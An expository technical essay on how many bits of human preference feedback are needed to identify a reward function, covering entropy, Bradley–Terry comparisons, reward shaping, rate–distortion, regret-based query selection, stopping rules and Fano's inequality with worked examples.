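# How many bits of human preference feedback it takes to pin down a reward function

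## What entropy says about an unknown objective

A reward function assigns a number to every outcome an AI system could cause, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It serves as the objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Training changes the system so that it collects more reward. A programmer can write the reward function for chess in one line, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer to a medical question or a considerate way of carrying a knife through a crowded kitchen. Developers therefore learn the function from people by showing a person two outcomes, asking which is better, and repeating this many thousands of times. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has been a common stage in training language models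 since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

Each answer gives a little information about what people want. Information theory lets us measure that information in bits and calculate how much uncertainty about the objective remains after any number of answers.

### Learning a reward function from comparisons

People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that qualities such as tone and politeness have no single correct response that a person could write down as a model. In their running example, a user asks whether the system knows who the president of South Africa is. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source,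 and the user preferred that reply. The recorded choice does not show how strong the preference was, or whether the correct name or the advice to check decided it. The preferred answer may not even be good, since Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong and the label can still be useful. Some projects collect finer grades, on scales of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce each grade to a choice between the two answers before training.

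The *intended objective*, R, is the reward function that the people giving feedback want the system to pursue. A *comparison* or *query*, Q, is a pair of outcomes shown to a labeller, and the *label*, L, is the labeller's judgement of which is better.

To work back from labels to R, the learner (the algorithm that processes the labels) needs a *labeller model*, meaning an assumption about how an objective turns into labels. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outcome A has reward r(A) and outcome B has reward r(B), the probability that the labeller picks A is

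P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The odds of A against B are then exp(r(A) − r(B)), so they grow exponentially with A's lead in reward. With no lead the labeller picks A half the time. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Only the lead matters. Add 10 to every reward and all the probabilities stay as they were, so comparisons can never settle the overall level of the reward function. That is no great loss, because the level has no bearing on which outcome is better.

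Fitting a reward model means choosing the function r under which the labels actually collected are as probable as possible. In practice, Liu and colleagues explain, developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach one that outputs a single score. Training then minimises the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the labelled pairs. With logarithms to base 2, this loss is already in bits. A model that gives every answer the same score assigns probability ½ to each label and has a loss of exactly 1 bit per label. (Most software uses natural logarithms, in which the same loss appears as 0.693.) If the model puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, the loss on that pair drops to 0.18 bits; if it puts the rejected answer ahead by 2, the loss is 3.07 bits.

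Fitting a reward function to preference data produces a single best fit. Thousands of other reward functions may fit nearly as well, even when the loss is low. Finding out how many candidates remain plausible requires a probability distribution over reward functions and a measure of how spread out that distribution is.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The measure comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about telegraphs and telephones. Shannon emphasized that the actual message "is one selected from a set of possible messages", since the equipment has to work for whichever one is selected. He considered the meaning of the messages irrelevant to the engineer.

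An unknown objective fits the same description. Before any labels arrive, there is a set of candidate reward functions, and one of them is R. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model the designer's true reward function as a random variable because the AI system does not know it. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, treat a single user's tastes the same way. The randomness describes the learner's ignorance, so R itself can still be definite. It may not be, though. Lambert stresses that preferences drift and that a reward function compresses many considerations into one number. A single fixed R is an idealisation, but the calculation needs one as a starting point.

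The *entropy* of R is the average number of bits needed to say which objective is the intended one, before any labels:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r),

where the sum runs over the candidates r and p(r) is the probability the learner gives to each. For n equally likely candidates this comes to log₂ n, so 2 candidates make 1 bit, 4 make 2 bits and 1,024 make 10. Equal probabilities give the largest entropy that n candidates can have. Entropy is zero only when a single candidate has all the probability.

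The *conditional entropy* is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the objective that remain once the learner has the labels:

H(R|L) = Σ p(l) H(R | L = l).

To compute it, take each possible label l, work out the entropy of R given that label, and average the results, weighting each by how likely the label is. The difference between the two entropies is the *mutual information*, the amount that the labels contribute to knowledge of the objective:

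I(R;L) = H(R) − H(R|L).

Shannon proved that the mutual information between the objective R and the label L is never negative. It is also symmetric, so it equals H(L) − H(L|R), the entropy of the label minus the entropy it would still have if one knew the objective. Pallone and colleagues use this form throughout. It is nearly always easier to calculate, because a label has two possible values while the objective may have millions. If the labeller never errs, R determines the label, so H(L|R) is zero and the information in a label equals the label's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer was.

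A label's entropy no longer equals the information it carries about the reward once something other than the objective influences the answer. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers the extreme case of a completely inattentive labeller with no bias towards either option. The labels are fair coin flips, so each has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about the reward. A dataset with an even split of answers can therefore be very informative or worthless, and the split alone isn't enough to tell which.

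Two rules connect these quantities. The *chain rule* is

H(R,L) = H(L) + H(R|L).

We can specify a label L and an objective R together by giving the label first and then whatever is still missing about the objective, so H(R,L) = H(L) + H(R|L). If the labeller makes no errors, a full description of R already determines the label, so H(R,L) = H(R) and the rule becomes H(R) = H(L) + H(R|L). The initial uncertainty about the objective is therefore the entropy of the label plus the average uncertainty that remains once the label is known. Shannon required this kind of additivity of any measure of uncertainty. He also required that the measure vary continuously with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely options. Only the logarithmic formula has all three properties, up to the choice of unit.

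The *data-processing inequality* concerns what happens after the labels are in. Write R̂ for the reward function the learner ends up with. If R̂ depends on R only through the labels, so that the three form a chain R → L → R̂, then

I(R;R̂) ≤ I(R;L).

Computation on the labels cannot add information about R that the labels lack. A larger network or a longer training run may only extract more of the information already there. Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to anything a designer might send to a system. They conclude that a reward function learned from a message with a fixed length of k bits shares at most k bits of information with the true one.

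A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about what people like from ordinary text before it receives any preference labels. The inequality still applies to those labels if the initial probabilities include this knowledge, so that H(R) is the uncertainty left after pretraining. If they leave it out, the chain R → L → R̂ does not hold, because R̂ also depends on information about R that did not come from the labels.

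### Three outcomes, worked through

Suppose a learner has to find only the order of three outcomes, A, B and C, from best to worst. If the six possible rankings are equally likely, the entropy at the start is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. The table shows which outcome wins each comparison under each ranking, assuming the labeller makes no errors.

| Ranking, best first | A against B | B against C | A against C |
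|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| A, C, B | A | C | A |
| B, A, C | B | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | B | C | C |

If the first question compares A and B, three rankings put A ahead and three put B ahead, so the answer is a fair coin flip to the learner and has an entropy of 1 bit. The label "A over B" leaves three rankings, ABC, ACB and CAB, and reduces the entropy over rankings by exactly 1 bit, to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

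Now ask about B and C. In two of the three surviving rankings C wins. The first label was bad news for B, and a B that has lost once is more likely to lose again. The answer is thus partly predictable, with probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, and its entropy is

⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits.

By the chain rule, 1.585 − 0.918 = 0.667 bits of uncertainty remain on average after the label. Counting the cases directly gives the same result. The label is "B over C" with probability ⅓, which leaves only ABC and no uncertainty, and "C over B" with probability ⅔, which leaves ACB and CAB and one more bit to find. The average is therefore ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 = ⅔ of a bit.

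The third comparison, A against C, yields the last 0.667 bits on average. It yields a full bit when two rankings are left and nothing when the learner could already deduce the answer. The three contributions, 1, 0.918 and 0.667, add up to the original 2.585. How much a comparison yields depends on which ones came before it. If the learner had started with B against C, that comparison would have yielded the full bit and A against B only 0.918. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), a paper on choosing questions well, describes the same pattern for reward functions in general, where each query yields at most 1 bit and the gain tends to shrink as learning goes on.

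### Eight outcomes

Suppose there are eight outcomes, such as eight draft replies to the same customer, with an unknown ranking from best to worst. The number of possible rankings is 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320. If all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 40,320 = 15.3 bits. The first error-free label, whichever of the 28 pairs it compares, reduces the possible rankings to 20,160 and the entropy to 14.3 bits.

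A ranking gives the order of outcomes under a reward function but not the size of the differences in reward between them.

### The part played by the prior

The number of bits needed depends on both the objective and the learner's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. Both examples assumed equal probabilities. Suppose the learner in the eight-outcome case already knows which draft is the worst. The other seven can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the entropy is 12.3 bits instead of 15.3, even though the customer's wishes are the same.

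When the prior is lopsided, a surprising label can rightly leave the learner less certain than before. In the three-outcome example, if the ranking ABC has a probability of 90% and the other five have 2% each, the entropy is 0.70 bits instead of 2.585. Comparing A with B now provides only about 0.33 bits on average, because the learner expects "A over B" with 94% confidence. If the labeller says "B over A", the three remaining rankings are equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.585 bits, more than double its previous value. This is consistent with Shannon's result that knowledge never increases uncertainty, which holds for the average over possible answers.

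The same example shows that a learner can have low entropy, meaning it is confident, and still be wrong. If the labeller's true ranking is CBA, the learner gave it a probability of 1 in 50, so singling it out takes log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits of evidence, compared with 2.585 bits when all six rankings start out equally likely.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robot arms that first watch a person demonstrate a task and then ask for comparisons, choosing each query to maximise the mutual information between the answer and the reward. People who demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee may be careful around the laptop but forget about their distance from a bystander. A robot that takes the demonstrations at face value starts with mistaken beliefs about the bystander and uses its early questions to correct them. Merker and colleagues instead deliberately gave the robot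 more initial uncertainty about the neglected features by making the prior flat on them, while keeping it confident on the well-taught features and near zero on irrelevant ones. In simulation, this prior beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

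## Decide which objectives to tell apart, and how finely

The number of bits a project needs depends on how many objectives the learner has to tell apart. In the eight-outcome example, finding the customer's whole ranking takes 15.3 bits, but a company that will only send the best reply needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A designer can calculate this number by listing the candidate objectives with their prior probabilities, merging those that would make the system behave the same way, and deciding how much error to accept in the rest.

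### Listing the candidates

Researchers usually describe each outcome by d numerical features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A candidate objective is then a set of d weights, and the prior is a probability distribution over those weights rather than over a list of reward functions.

What the prior assumes about the weights can change the count enormously. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, consider people who care about only k of the d features. Someone choosing a smartphone may look at the price, the camera and the interface and ignore where the factory is. Take 1,000 features. If each has an even chance of mattering, independently of the rest, it takes 1,000 bits to say which ones do. If exactly 10 matter and all sets of 10 are equally likely, it takes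 78. (The sizes of the weights cost extra in both cases.)

Yao and colleagues prove a matching result, that the best achievable error after n comparisons shrinks like d/n in general, and like (k/n) log(d/k) when only k features matter. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, those rates are 1,000/n and 46/n, ignoring constant factors. The estimator that attains the lower error has to try every possible set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. A standard method that penalises the total size of the weights gets close under an extra condition on the data. The saving depends on the assumption that only k features matter. If an eleventh feature matters and the prior gave that possibility zero probability, no number of labels will reveal it.

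### Merging objectives that lead to the same behaviour

Let C stand for whatever the designer wants to get out of the objective, such as the identity of the best reply. R determines C, so the chain rule gives

H(R) = H(C) + H(R|C).

In the eight-outcome example this is 15.3 = 3 + 12.3, where the 12.3 bits are the order of the seven replies that the company will never send. The 40,320 rankings fall into eight groups of 5,040, and the learner only has to find the right group. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a grouping an invariance partition. (Finding the best reply still takes at least seven comparisons, because each of the others has to lose at least once.)

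Some merges are safe in almost any task. The learner can ignore the scale of the rewards as well as their overall level, since multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no choice. A less obvious merge applies when a system acts over many steps. The system moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. Later rewards count for slightly less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The sum of the discounted rewards is the *return* of the trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

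Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can change the rewards in such a task drastically without changing which policies are optimal. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds a term for the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same term, so after T steps the return has changed only by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Since the starting state does not depend on the policy, every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

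Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns 10 points for reaching its dock, and let Φ(s) be minus its distance from the dock. Shaping then rewards the robot for getting closer. Because of the discount, it also gives a small bonus on every step to a robot that circles at a constant distance, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that loops can carry positive shaping rewards like these. The robot still gains nothing by circling, since the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total under every policy. A learner would therefore waste labels trying to tell the shaped rewards from the original ones, even though the two look very different when written out as tables.

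Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, shaping is the only change of this kind that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding a constant c to the reward of every step is a special case of shaping, in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). This works only if the task never ends. If it can end, Skalse and colleagues require the final states to have a potential of zero, and a constant bonus per step can then make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

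A designer who knows the environment can merge more reward functions. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for X and 0 for Y have the same average as 2 for each, so the two reward functions produce the same behaviour. But if the system later runs somewhere that the action leads to X nine times in ten, the averages become 3.6 and 2, and the difference may change what it does. Skalse and colleagues show that if the labels leave this kind of ambiguity, an action's average reward in the new environment can take any value wherever the probabilities have changed. Merging such reward functions therefore saves bits only if the designer is sure where the system will run.

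### Which differences the labels can detect

The labels also put reward functions into groups, since some differences between reward functions never affect any answer. For the project, each of these groups should fit inside one of the designer's. If two reward functions would produce the same labels but different behaviour, the labels cannot supply all the bits required. Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences unlimited comparisons can detect, both for whole trajectories and for fragments of any length. The table gives their results for tasks that never end.

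| Change to the reward function | Whole trajectories, error-free | Whole trajectories, Bradley–Terry | Fragments, error-free | Fragments, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Not detectable | Detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Add a constant to every step | Not detectable | Not detectable | Sometimes | Detectable |
| Potential-based shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Not detectable | Not detectable | Sometimes | Detectable |

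Comparing fragments reveals more because a fragment can stop anywhere. Shaping changes a fragment's return according to the state where it ends. A constant added at each step adds more to a long fragment than to a short one, whereas a constant added to each outcome as a whole adds the same amount to both.

Labels with Bradley–Terry errors reveal more about the reward function than error-free labels do. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, an error-free labeller picks A every time, and would do the same if the difference were 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that increase raises the share of answers for A from 73% to 88%, so a learner who repeats the question often enough can measure the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form and on unlimited repetitions of each pair. The learner also has to know how sensitive the labeller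 is to differences in reward. Otherwise, it can't distinguish large rewards and low sensitivity from small rewards and high sensitivity.

Some tasks depend on how much better one option is than another, while others depend only on the order. A company that picks one of eight replies and sends it needs only the order. The order is not enough if a system must choose between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C favour the certain option, while rewards of 10, 1 and 0 put them in the same order but favour the coin flip. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons of trajectories are insufficient when the environment is random. Asking people to compare gambles solves the problem in principle. Error-free comparisons of gambles over whole trajectories determine the reward function up to rescaling, shaping with equal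 starting potentials, and the rewards of steps that can never occur.

### Why a real-valued reward needs a tolerance

After the merging, a reward function usually still contains weights that can be any real number, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Suppose a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Placing it in one of 100 equal intervals takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and placing it in one of 1,000 takes about 9.97. Each further decimal place takes about 3.32 more bits.

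Textbooks define a *differential entropy* for continuous quantities,

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx,

where p is now a probability density. It does not count the bits needed to specify X, and it can be negative. CommIT's *Connections Between Discrete and Continuous Entropy*, a teaching text from TU Berlin, gives the example of a number spread evenly between 0 and ½. Its density is 2, so its differential entropy is −1 bit. Rounding to steps of size Δ takes about h(X) − log₂ Δ bits, which for steps of ⅛ is −1 + 3 = 2. That is correct, since four such steps fit between 0 and ½. Differential entropy depends on the unit as well. Restating a price in pennies instead of pounds raises it by 6.64 bits, though nobody has become less certain about the price.

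Mutual information does not depend on the unit or the step size, because both cancel when we subtract one entropy from the other. We can therefore calculate how many bits a set of labels gave us about a real-valued objective without choosing a step size. To calculate how many bits are still missing, we have to decide how precisely we want to know the objective.

Suppose a reward function has ten independent weights, each spread evenly over a known range, and one part in a hundred of that range is precise enough. Each weight then takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so all ten take about 66. Accepting one part in ten halves the total to 33. If only the ratios of the weights matter, because positive rescaling changes nothing, there are nine free numbers and the total is roughly 60 bits. If the designer knows that exactly three of the ten weights differ from zero, it takes 6.9 bits to say which three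 and 19.9 to give their values, or about 27 in all.

### The rate–distortion function

One part in a hundred is a crude tolerance, because an error in one weight may be harmless while the same error in another is disastrous. Shannon's rate–distortion theory, which engineers developed further for compressing sound and images, allows any measure of error. It gives the number of bits required as

B(D) = min I(R;R̂), over all p(r̂|r) for which E[d(R,R̂)] ≤ D.

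(Textbooks usually write R(D), but R here is the intended objective.) As before, R̂ is the reward function the learner ends up with. The distortion d(r, r̂) is the harm done when the intended objective is r and the system pursues r̂. D is the average harm the designer will accept, and E takes the average over the prior and over any randomness in what the learner ends up with. The conditional probability p(r̂|r) describes how R̂ depends on R, and the minimum runs over every such dependence that keeps the average harm within D. B(D) is thus the smallest amount of information about the intended objective that any adequate result can contain. By the data-processing inequality the labels must carry at least as much, so

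I(R;L) ≥ B(D).

In the eight-outcome example, let the distortion be 0 if the learner names the right favourite and 1 otherwise. With D = 0, the formula gives 3 bits, as before. A company that can tolerate the wrong favourite one time in ten needs 2.25 bits.

For a single weight with a normal distribution of variance σ², and the squared error as distortion, the function is

B(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) when D is less than σ², and 0 otherwise.

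A typical error of a tenth of the standard deviation means D = σ²/100 and takes 3.32 bits per weight. Each halving of the typical error takes one more bit per weight. If the designer can accept an error as large as the initial uncertainty, the learner needs no bits, because it can guess the average.

Merging is also a special case. When the distortion is the *regret*, meaning the intended reward that a system loses by acting on r̂ instead of r, two reward functions that lead to equally good behaviour have zero distortion, and no bits are needed to tell them apart. Regret is the right measure for most projects, because I(R;L) is only a means to good behaviour, but it is hard to compute because it requires a planner that can find the best behaviour for any candidate reward function.

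### Entropy or regret as the target

Many methods for choosing comparisons pick the pair whose answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the weights the most. The objection is that such a method uses labels on differences that never change behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car on a three-lane road. Their distance from the user's weights varied evenly, but the loss in driving quality took only a few distinct values, because large groups of weights led to practically the same path.

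They therefore proposed a rule based on regret. It takes two sets of weights that are both plausible given the answers so far, finds the best path under each, and shows the user the two paths for which choosing the wrong one would cause the largest loss. They compared this with an entropy-based method over ten questions, repeating each experiment 200 times with simulated users. With four features, the two did about equally well, even though the entropy method found weights closer to the user's. With more features, the regret method brought the loss near zero by the eighth question, while the entropy method still had a median loss of about 0.05 after ten, and up to 0.2 in the upper part of its range. In the third task, a robot had to cross a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. The regret method found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while the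 entropy method still had an average loss of about 0.15 after eight.

Some of the regret method's advantage might come from easier questions. In the four-feature task, simulated users answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94 under the regret method and 0.84 under the entropy method. But in the site-crossing task the average was 0.99 under both methods and the gap in results was still wide, so the choice of target seems to matter even when the questions are equally easy.

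Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid the need for a planner. The designer supplies a measure f of how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters for the project. For each possible question, the learner simulates an answer, updates its probabilities, draws two reward functions from them and computes f. The average value of f is the question's score, or acquisition function, and the learner asks the question with the highest score. Once all the plausible reward functions agree under f, further questions have no value, even if the weights remain uncertain. Minimising entropy is a special case of this method, with the logarithm of a reward function's probability in place of f.

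They tried measures based on predicted answers, on the relative rewards of a set of trajectories, and on EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and rescaling. In each experiment the learner asked its questions in one setting and had to use the reward function in another:

- an artificial task with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting
- a simulated robot arm feeding a patient, with questions about one make of arm and use on another
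- comments from a Reddit forum on pets' health, with the result applied to a philosophy forum

The new method beat the entropy method in all three, by up to 85%. That figure makes entropy look like a worse target than it is, because the measures f also used examples from the new setting and the entropy method had none. All the answers also came from simulated users. On the Reddit comments, the measure based on predicted answers beat the one based on relative rewards even when both were scored on relative rewards. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because the method chooses questions one at a time instead of planning ahead.

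The advantage of entropy is that it can be used without knowing in advance what the reward function is for. Wilde and colleagues found that weights very close to the user's, with an error below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the best path in every new driving scenario they tried. When the weights were less accurate, loss in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with loss in the original scenario, but only 0.28 with error in the weights. In the site-crossing task, neither measure predicted loss in new scenarios, because learning about the areas on one route reveals little about those on another. A project should count bits of behaviour if the use of its reward function is known, but has a reason to use more feedback to learn the weights themselves if the function will be reused in unforeseen settings.

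### When to stop asking

The same disagreement determines when a project has enough labels. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives each question a penalty and stops the learner when no remaining question would yield more information than its penalty. In four simulated tasks, this rule came close to the highest achievable total of information minus penalties. Someone still has to choose how large the penalty is relative to a bit of information. The researchers set it by simulating 100 users and finding where learning levelled off.

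Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared an entropy rule with a regret rule for a learner that receives feedback without choosing it. The entropy rule stops when

(H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)

passes a threshold, where H is the current entropy of the weights. The weights are continuous, so their entropy has no natural minimum, and the researchers had to take H_max and H_min from trial runs. The regret rule uses

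(V* − V) / (V* − V_random),

where V* is the value of the best policy, V that of the learner's policy and V_random that of acting at random. The result is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for one no better than chance. The learner stops once it is 95% sure that this number is below a chosen limit.

Each rule's score was its F1, averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 is 1 if the rule always stops when the feedback is sufficient and never stops too early. On a simulated grid of 25 squares, the regret rule scored 0.20 with comparisons and the entropy rule scored 0.08. With demonstrations, the scores were 0.89 and 0.17. The regret rule did better because the learner often had a good policy while it was still very uncertain about the weights.

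I would not read much into the exact gap. The regret rule's limits ran up to 1.5, which is loose enough to accept policies worse than chance, and the entropy came from the harmonic mean estimator, which is notoriously unstable. A score of 0.20 is also poor for any stopping rule.

A learner can also decide question by question whether to ask for a label. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), it asks only when it is unsure enough which of two answers is better. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels is then at most proportional to d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the gap in reward between the best answer and the others. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the bound.

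## Bound the information in a series of comparisons

The number of bits a project needs determines the smallest number of labels that could supply them. A label with two possible values carries at most 1 bit, so n labels should carry at most n bits. Proving this takes some care because a learner often picks each comparison after seeing the earlier answers, which might seem to let it exceed this limit.

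### The proof, line by line

Let Q₁, …, Qₙ be the comparisons and L₁, …, Lₙ their labels, and let Zᵢ be the record of the first i comparisons together with their labels. The conditional mutual information I(R;X|Y) is the average amount that X adds to knowledge of the objective R for someone who already has Y. By the chain rule, the information in the whole record is the sum of what each round adds to the rounds before it:

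I(R;Zₙ) = Σ I(R; Qᵢ, Lᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁).

Each round has two parts, the comparison and then the label, so the chain rule splits each term again:

I(R;Zₙ) = Σ [ I(R; Qᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁) + I(R; Lᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ) ].

The first term in the brackets is zero. The learner picks Qᵢ by looking at the record and perhaps consulting a random number generator that has nothing to do with R. Anyone who has the record therefore learns nothing more about R from the learner's choice. Only the label terms remain, and each is a difference between two entropies:

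I(R;Zₙ) = Σ [ H(Lᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ) − H(Lᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ, R) ].

The entropy after the minus sign cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the sum larger. The other entropy belongs to a label with two possible values and is at most 1 bit. Hence

I(R;Zₙ) ≤ Σ H(Lᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ) ≤ n.

Writing L for the whole record, as before, this becomes

H(R|L) ≥ H(R) − n.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019) prove a sharper version in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. They show that the total is at most the sum of I(R; Lᵢ | Qᵢ), the information that each label would carry by itself. This assumes that a label depends on the past only through the comparison and the objective. The n-bit bound holds without this assumption, even if labellers get tired, remember their previous answers or repeat their own mistakes.

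The bound does need the query terms to be zero. They may not be if the labeller knows something about R and chooses which pair to compare, because that choice can carry information about R.

### Why adaptive choice does not break the bound

Counting the possible records gives the same limit. If the learner uses no randomness, its first comparison is fixed, and the earlier answers determine each later comparison. The n answers therefore determine the whole record, so there are at most 2ⁿ possible records, however the learner chooses its comparisons.

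The eight-outcome example has 40,320 possible rankings. Fifteen answers produce at most 32,768 different records, so some rankings must share a record and the learner cannot always tell them apart. The learner therefore needs at least 16 comparisons, which allow up to 65,536 records. This minimum agrees with the 15.3 bits of entropy, but the bound does not guarantee that 16 comparisons are enough.

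Scarlett and Cevher apply the same reasoning to group testing, in which a laboratory looks for a few defective items by testing items in pools. Each test shows whether the pool contains at least one defective item. Finding 10 defective items among 1,000 takes 78 bits, the same as finding which 10 of 1,000 features a person cares about. The laboratory therefore needs at least 78 error-free tests, whether it fixes all the pools in advance or designs each one after seeing the earlier results. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) likewise applies the chain rule conditionally on the history, so its lower bound for learning from partly misleading feedback also covers learners that choose their queries adaptively.

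### An average over possible answers

The limit of 1 bit per label applies to the average over the answers a labeller might give, and a single answer can provide much more. Suppose 1,024 objectives are equally likely and only one of them puts outcome A above outcome B. If an error-free labeller picks A, the learner's uncertainty falls from 10 bits to zero. But the probability of that answer is only 1 in 1,024, and the comparison yields 0.011 bits on average.

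A surprising answer can also increase the uncertainty, as the lopsided prior over three rankings showed. If labellers make errors, this can happen even with only two objectives. Suppose the objectives have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits, and imply different labels for a comparison. Suppose also that the *flip rate*, the probability that a label is the opposite of what the intended objective implies, is 0.2. The surprising label, which the less likely objective implies, then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the labeller gives it, the probability of the first objective falls to 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits.

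| Label | Probability | Entropy afterwards | Fall in entropy | Shift in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Surprising | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.42 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column is a different way to score a single answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use it to choose queries for a robot. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here from the learner's old beliefs to its new ones:

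Σ p(r|l) log₂ [ p(r|l) / p(r) ].

This is never negative. By this measure, the surprising label was more informative because it changed the learner's beliefs more, even though it left the learner less sure. Both measures average to the mutual information.

The average is right for planning a budget, since nobody knows yet what the labellers will answer. After the labels are in, a team that can compute the probabilities of the candidate objectives should compute their entropy directly, which may be above or below H(R) − n.

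### From leftover bits to a probability of error

Bits of remaining uncertainty are hard to interpret. Fano's inequality turns them into a minimum probability that the learner has the wrong objective. Let there be M candidates, let R̂ be the learner's choice among them, and let P be the probability that R̂ differs from R. Then

H(R|R̂) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of an event with probability P.

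The proof adds one variable, E, which is 1 if the learner is wrong and 0 if it is right. R and R̂ together determine E, so including it changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

H(R|R̂) = H(E|R̂) + H(R|E,R̂).

We can find R from R̂ by asking whether the learner is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other M − 1 candidates is correct. The answer to the first question has an entropy of at most H₂(P). The second question arises only with probability P, so its answer adds at most P log₂(M − 1).

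By the data-processing inequality, H(R|R̂) is at least H(R|L), which is at least H(R) − n. If all M candidates are equally likely, H(R) is log₂ M. Replacing H₂(P) by its maximum of 1 and M − 1 by M then leads to the simpler form

P ≥ 1 − (n + 1) / log₂ M.

To be right with probability 1 − δ, the learner therefore needs at least (1 − δ) log₂ M − 1 labels.

The simpler form gives no useful bound for two candidates because its right-hand side is never positive, but the full inequality can be exact. Suppose two objectives are equally likely and the learner has one label with a flip rate of 0.2. The remaining entropy is 0.72 bits, which equals H₂(0.2), so the learner must be wrong at least 20% of the time. Choosing the objective that the label indicates achieves this minimum error rate.

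Fano's inequality can be very weak when there are many candidates and few labels. After ten comparisons in the eight-outcome example, its simpler form gives a probability of error of at least 28%. Counting gives a much tighter bound. Ten labels allow at most 1,024 different records and so at most 1,024 different guesses, each with a prior probability of 1 in 40,320, so the learner is wrong at least 97.5% of the time. Scarlett and Cevher list this weakness among the method's limitations, along with poor results when the prior is very uneven.

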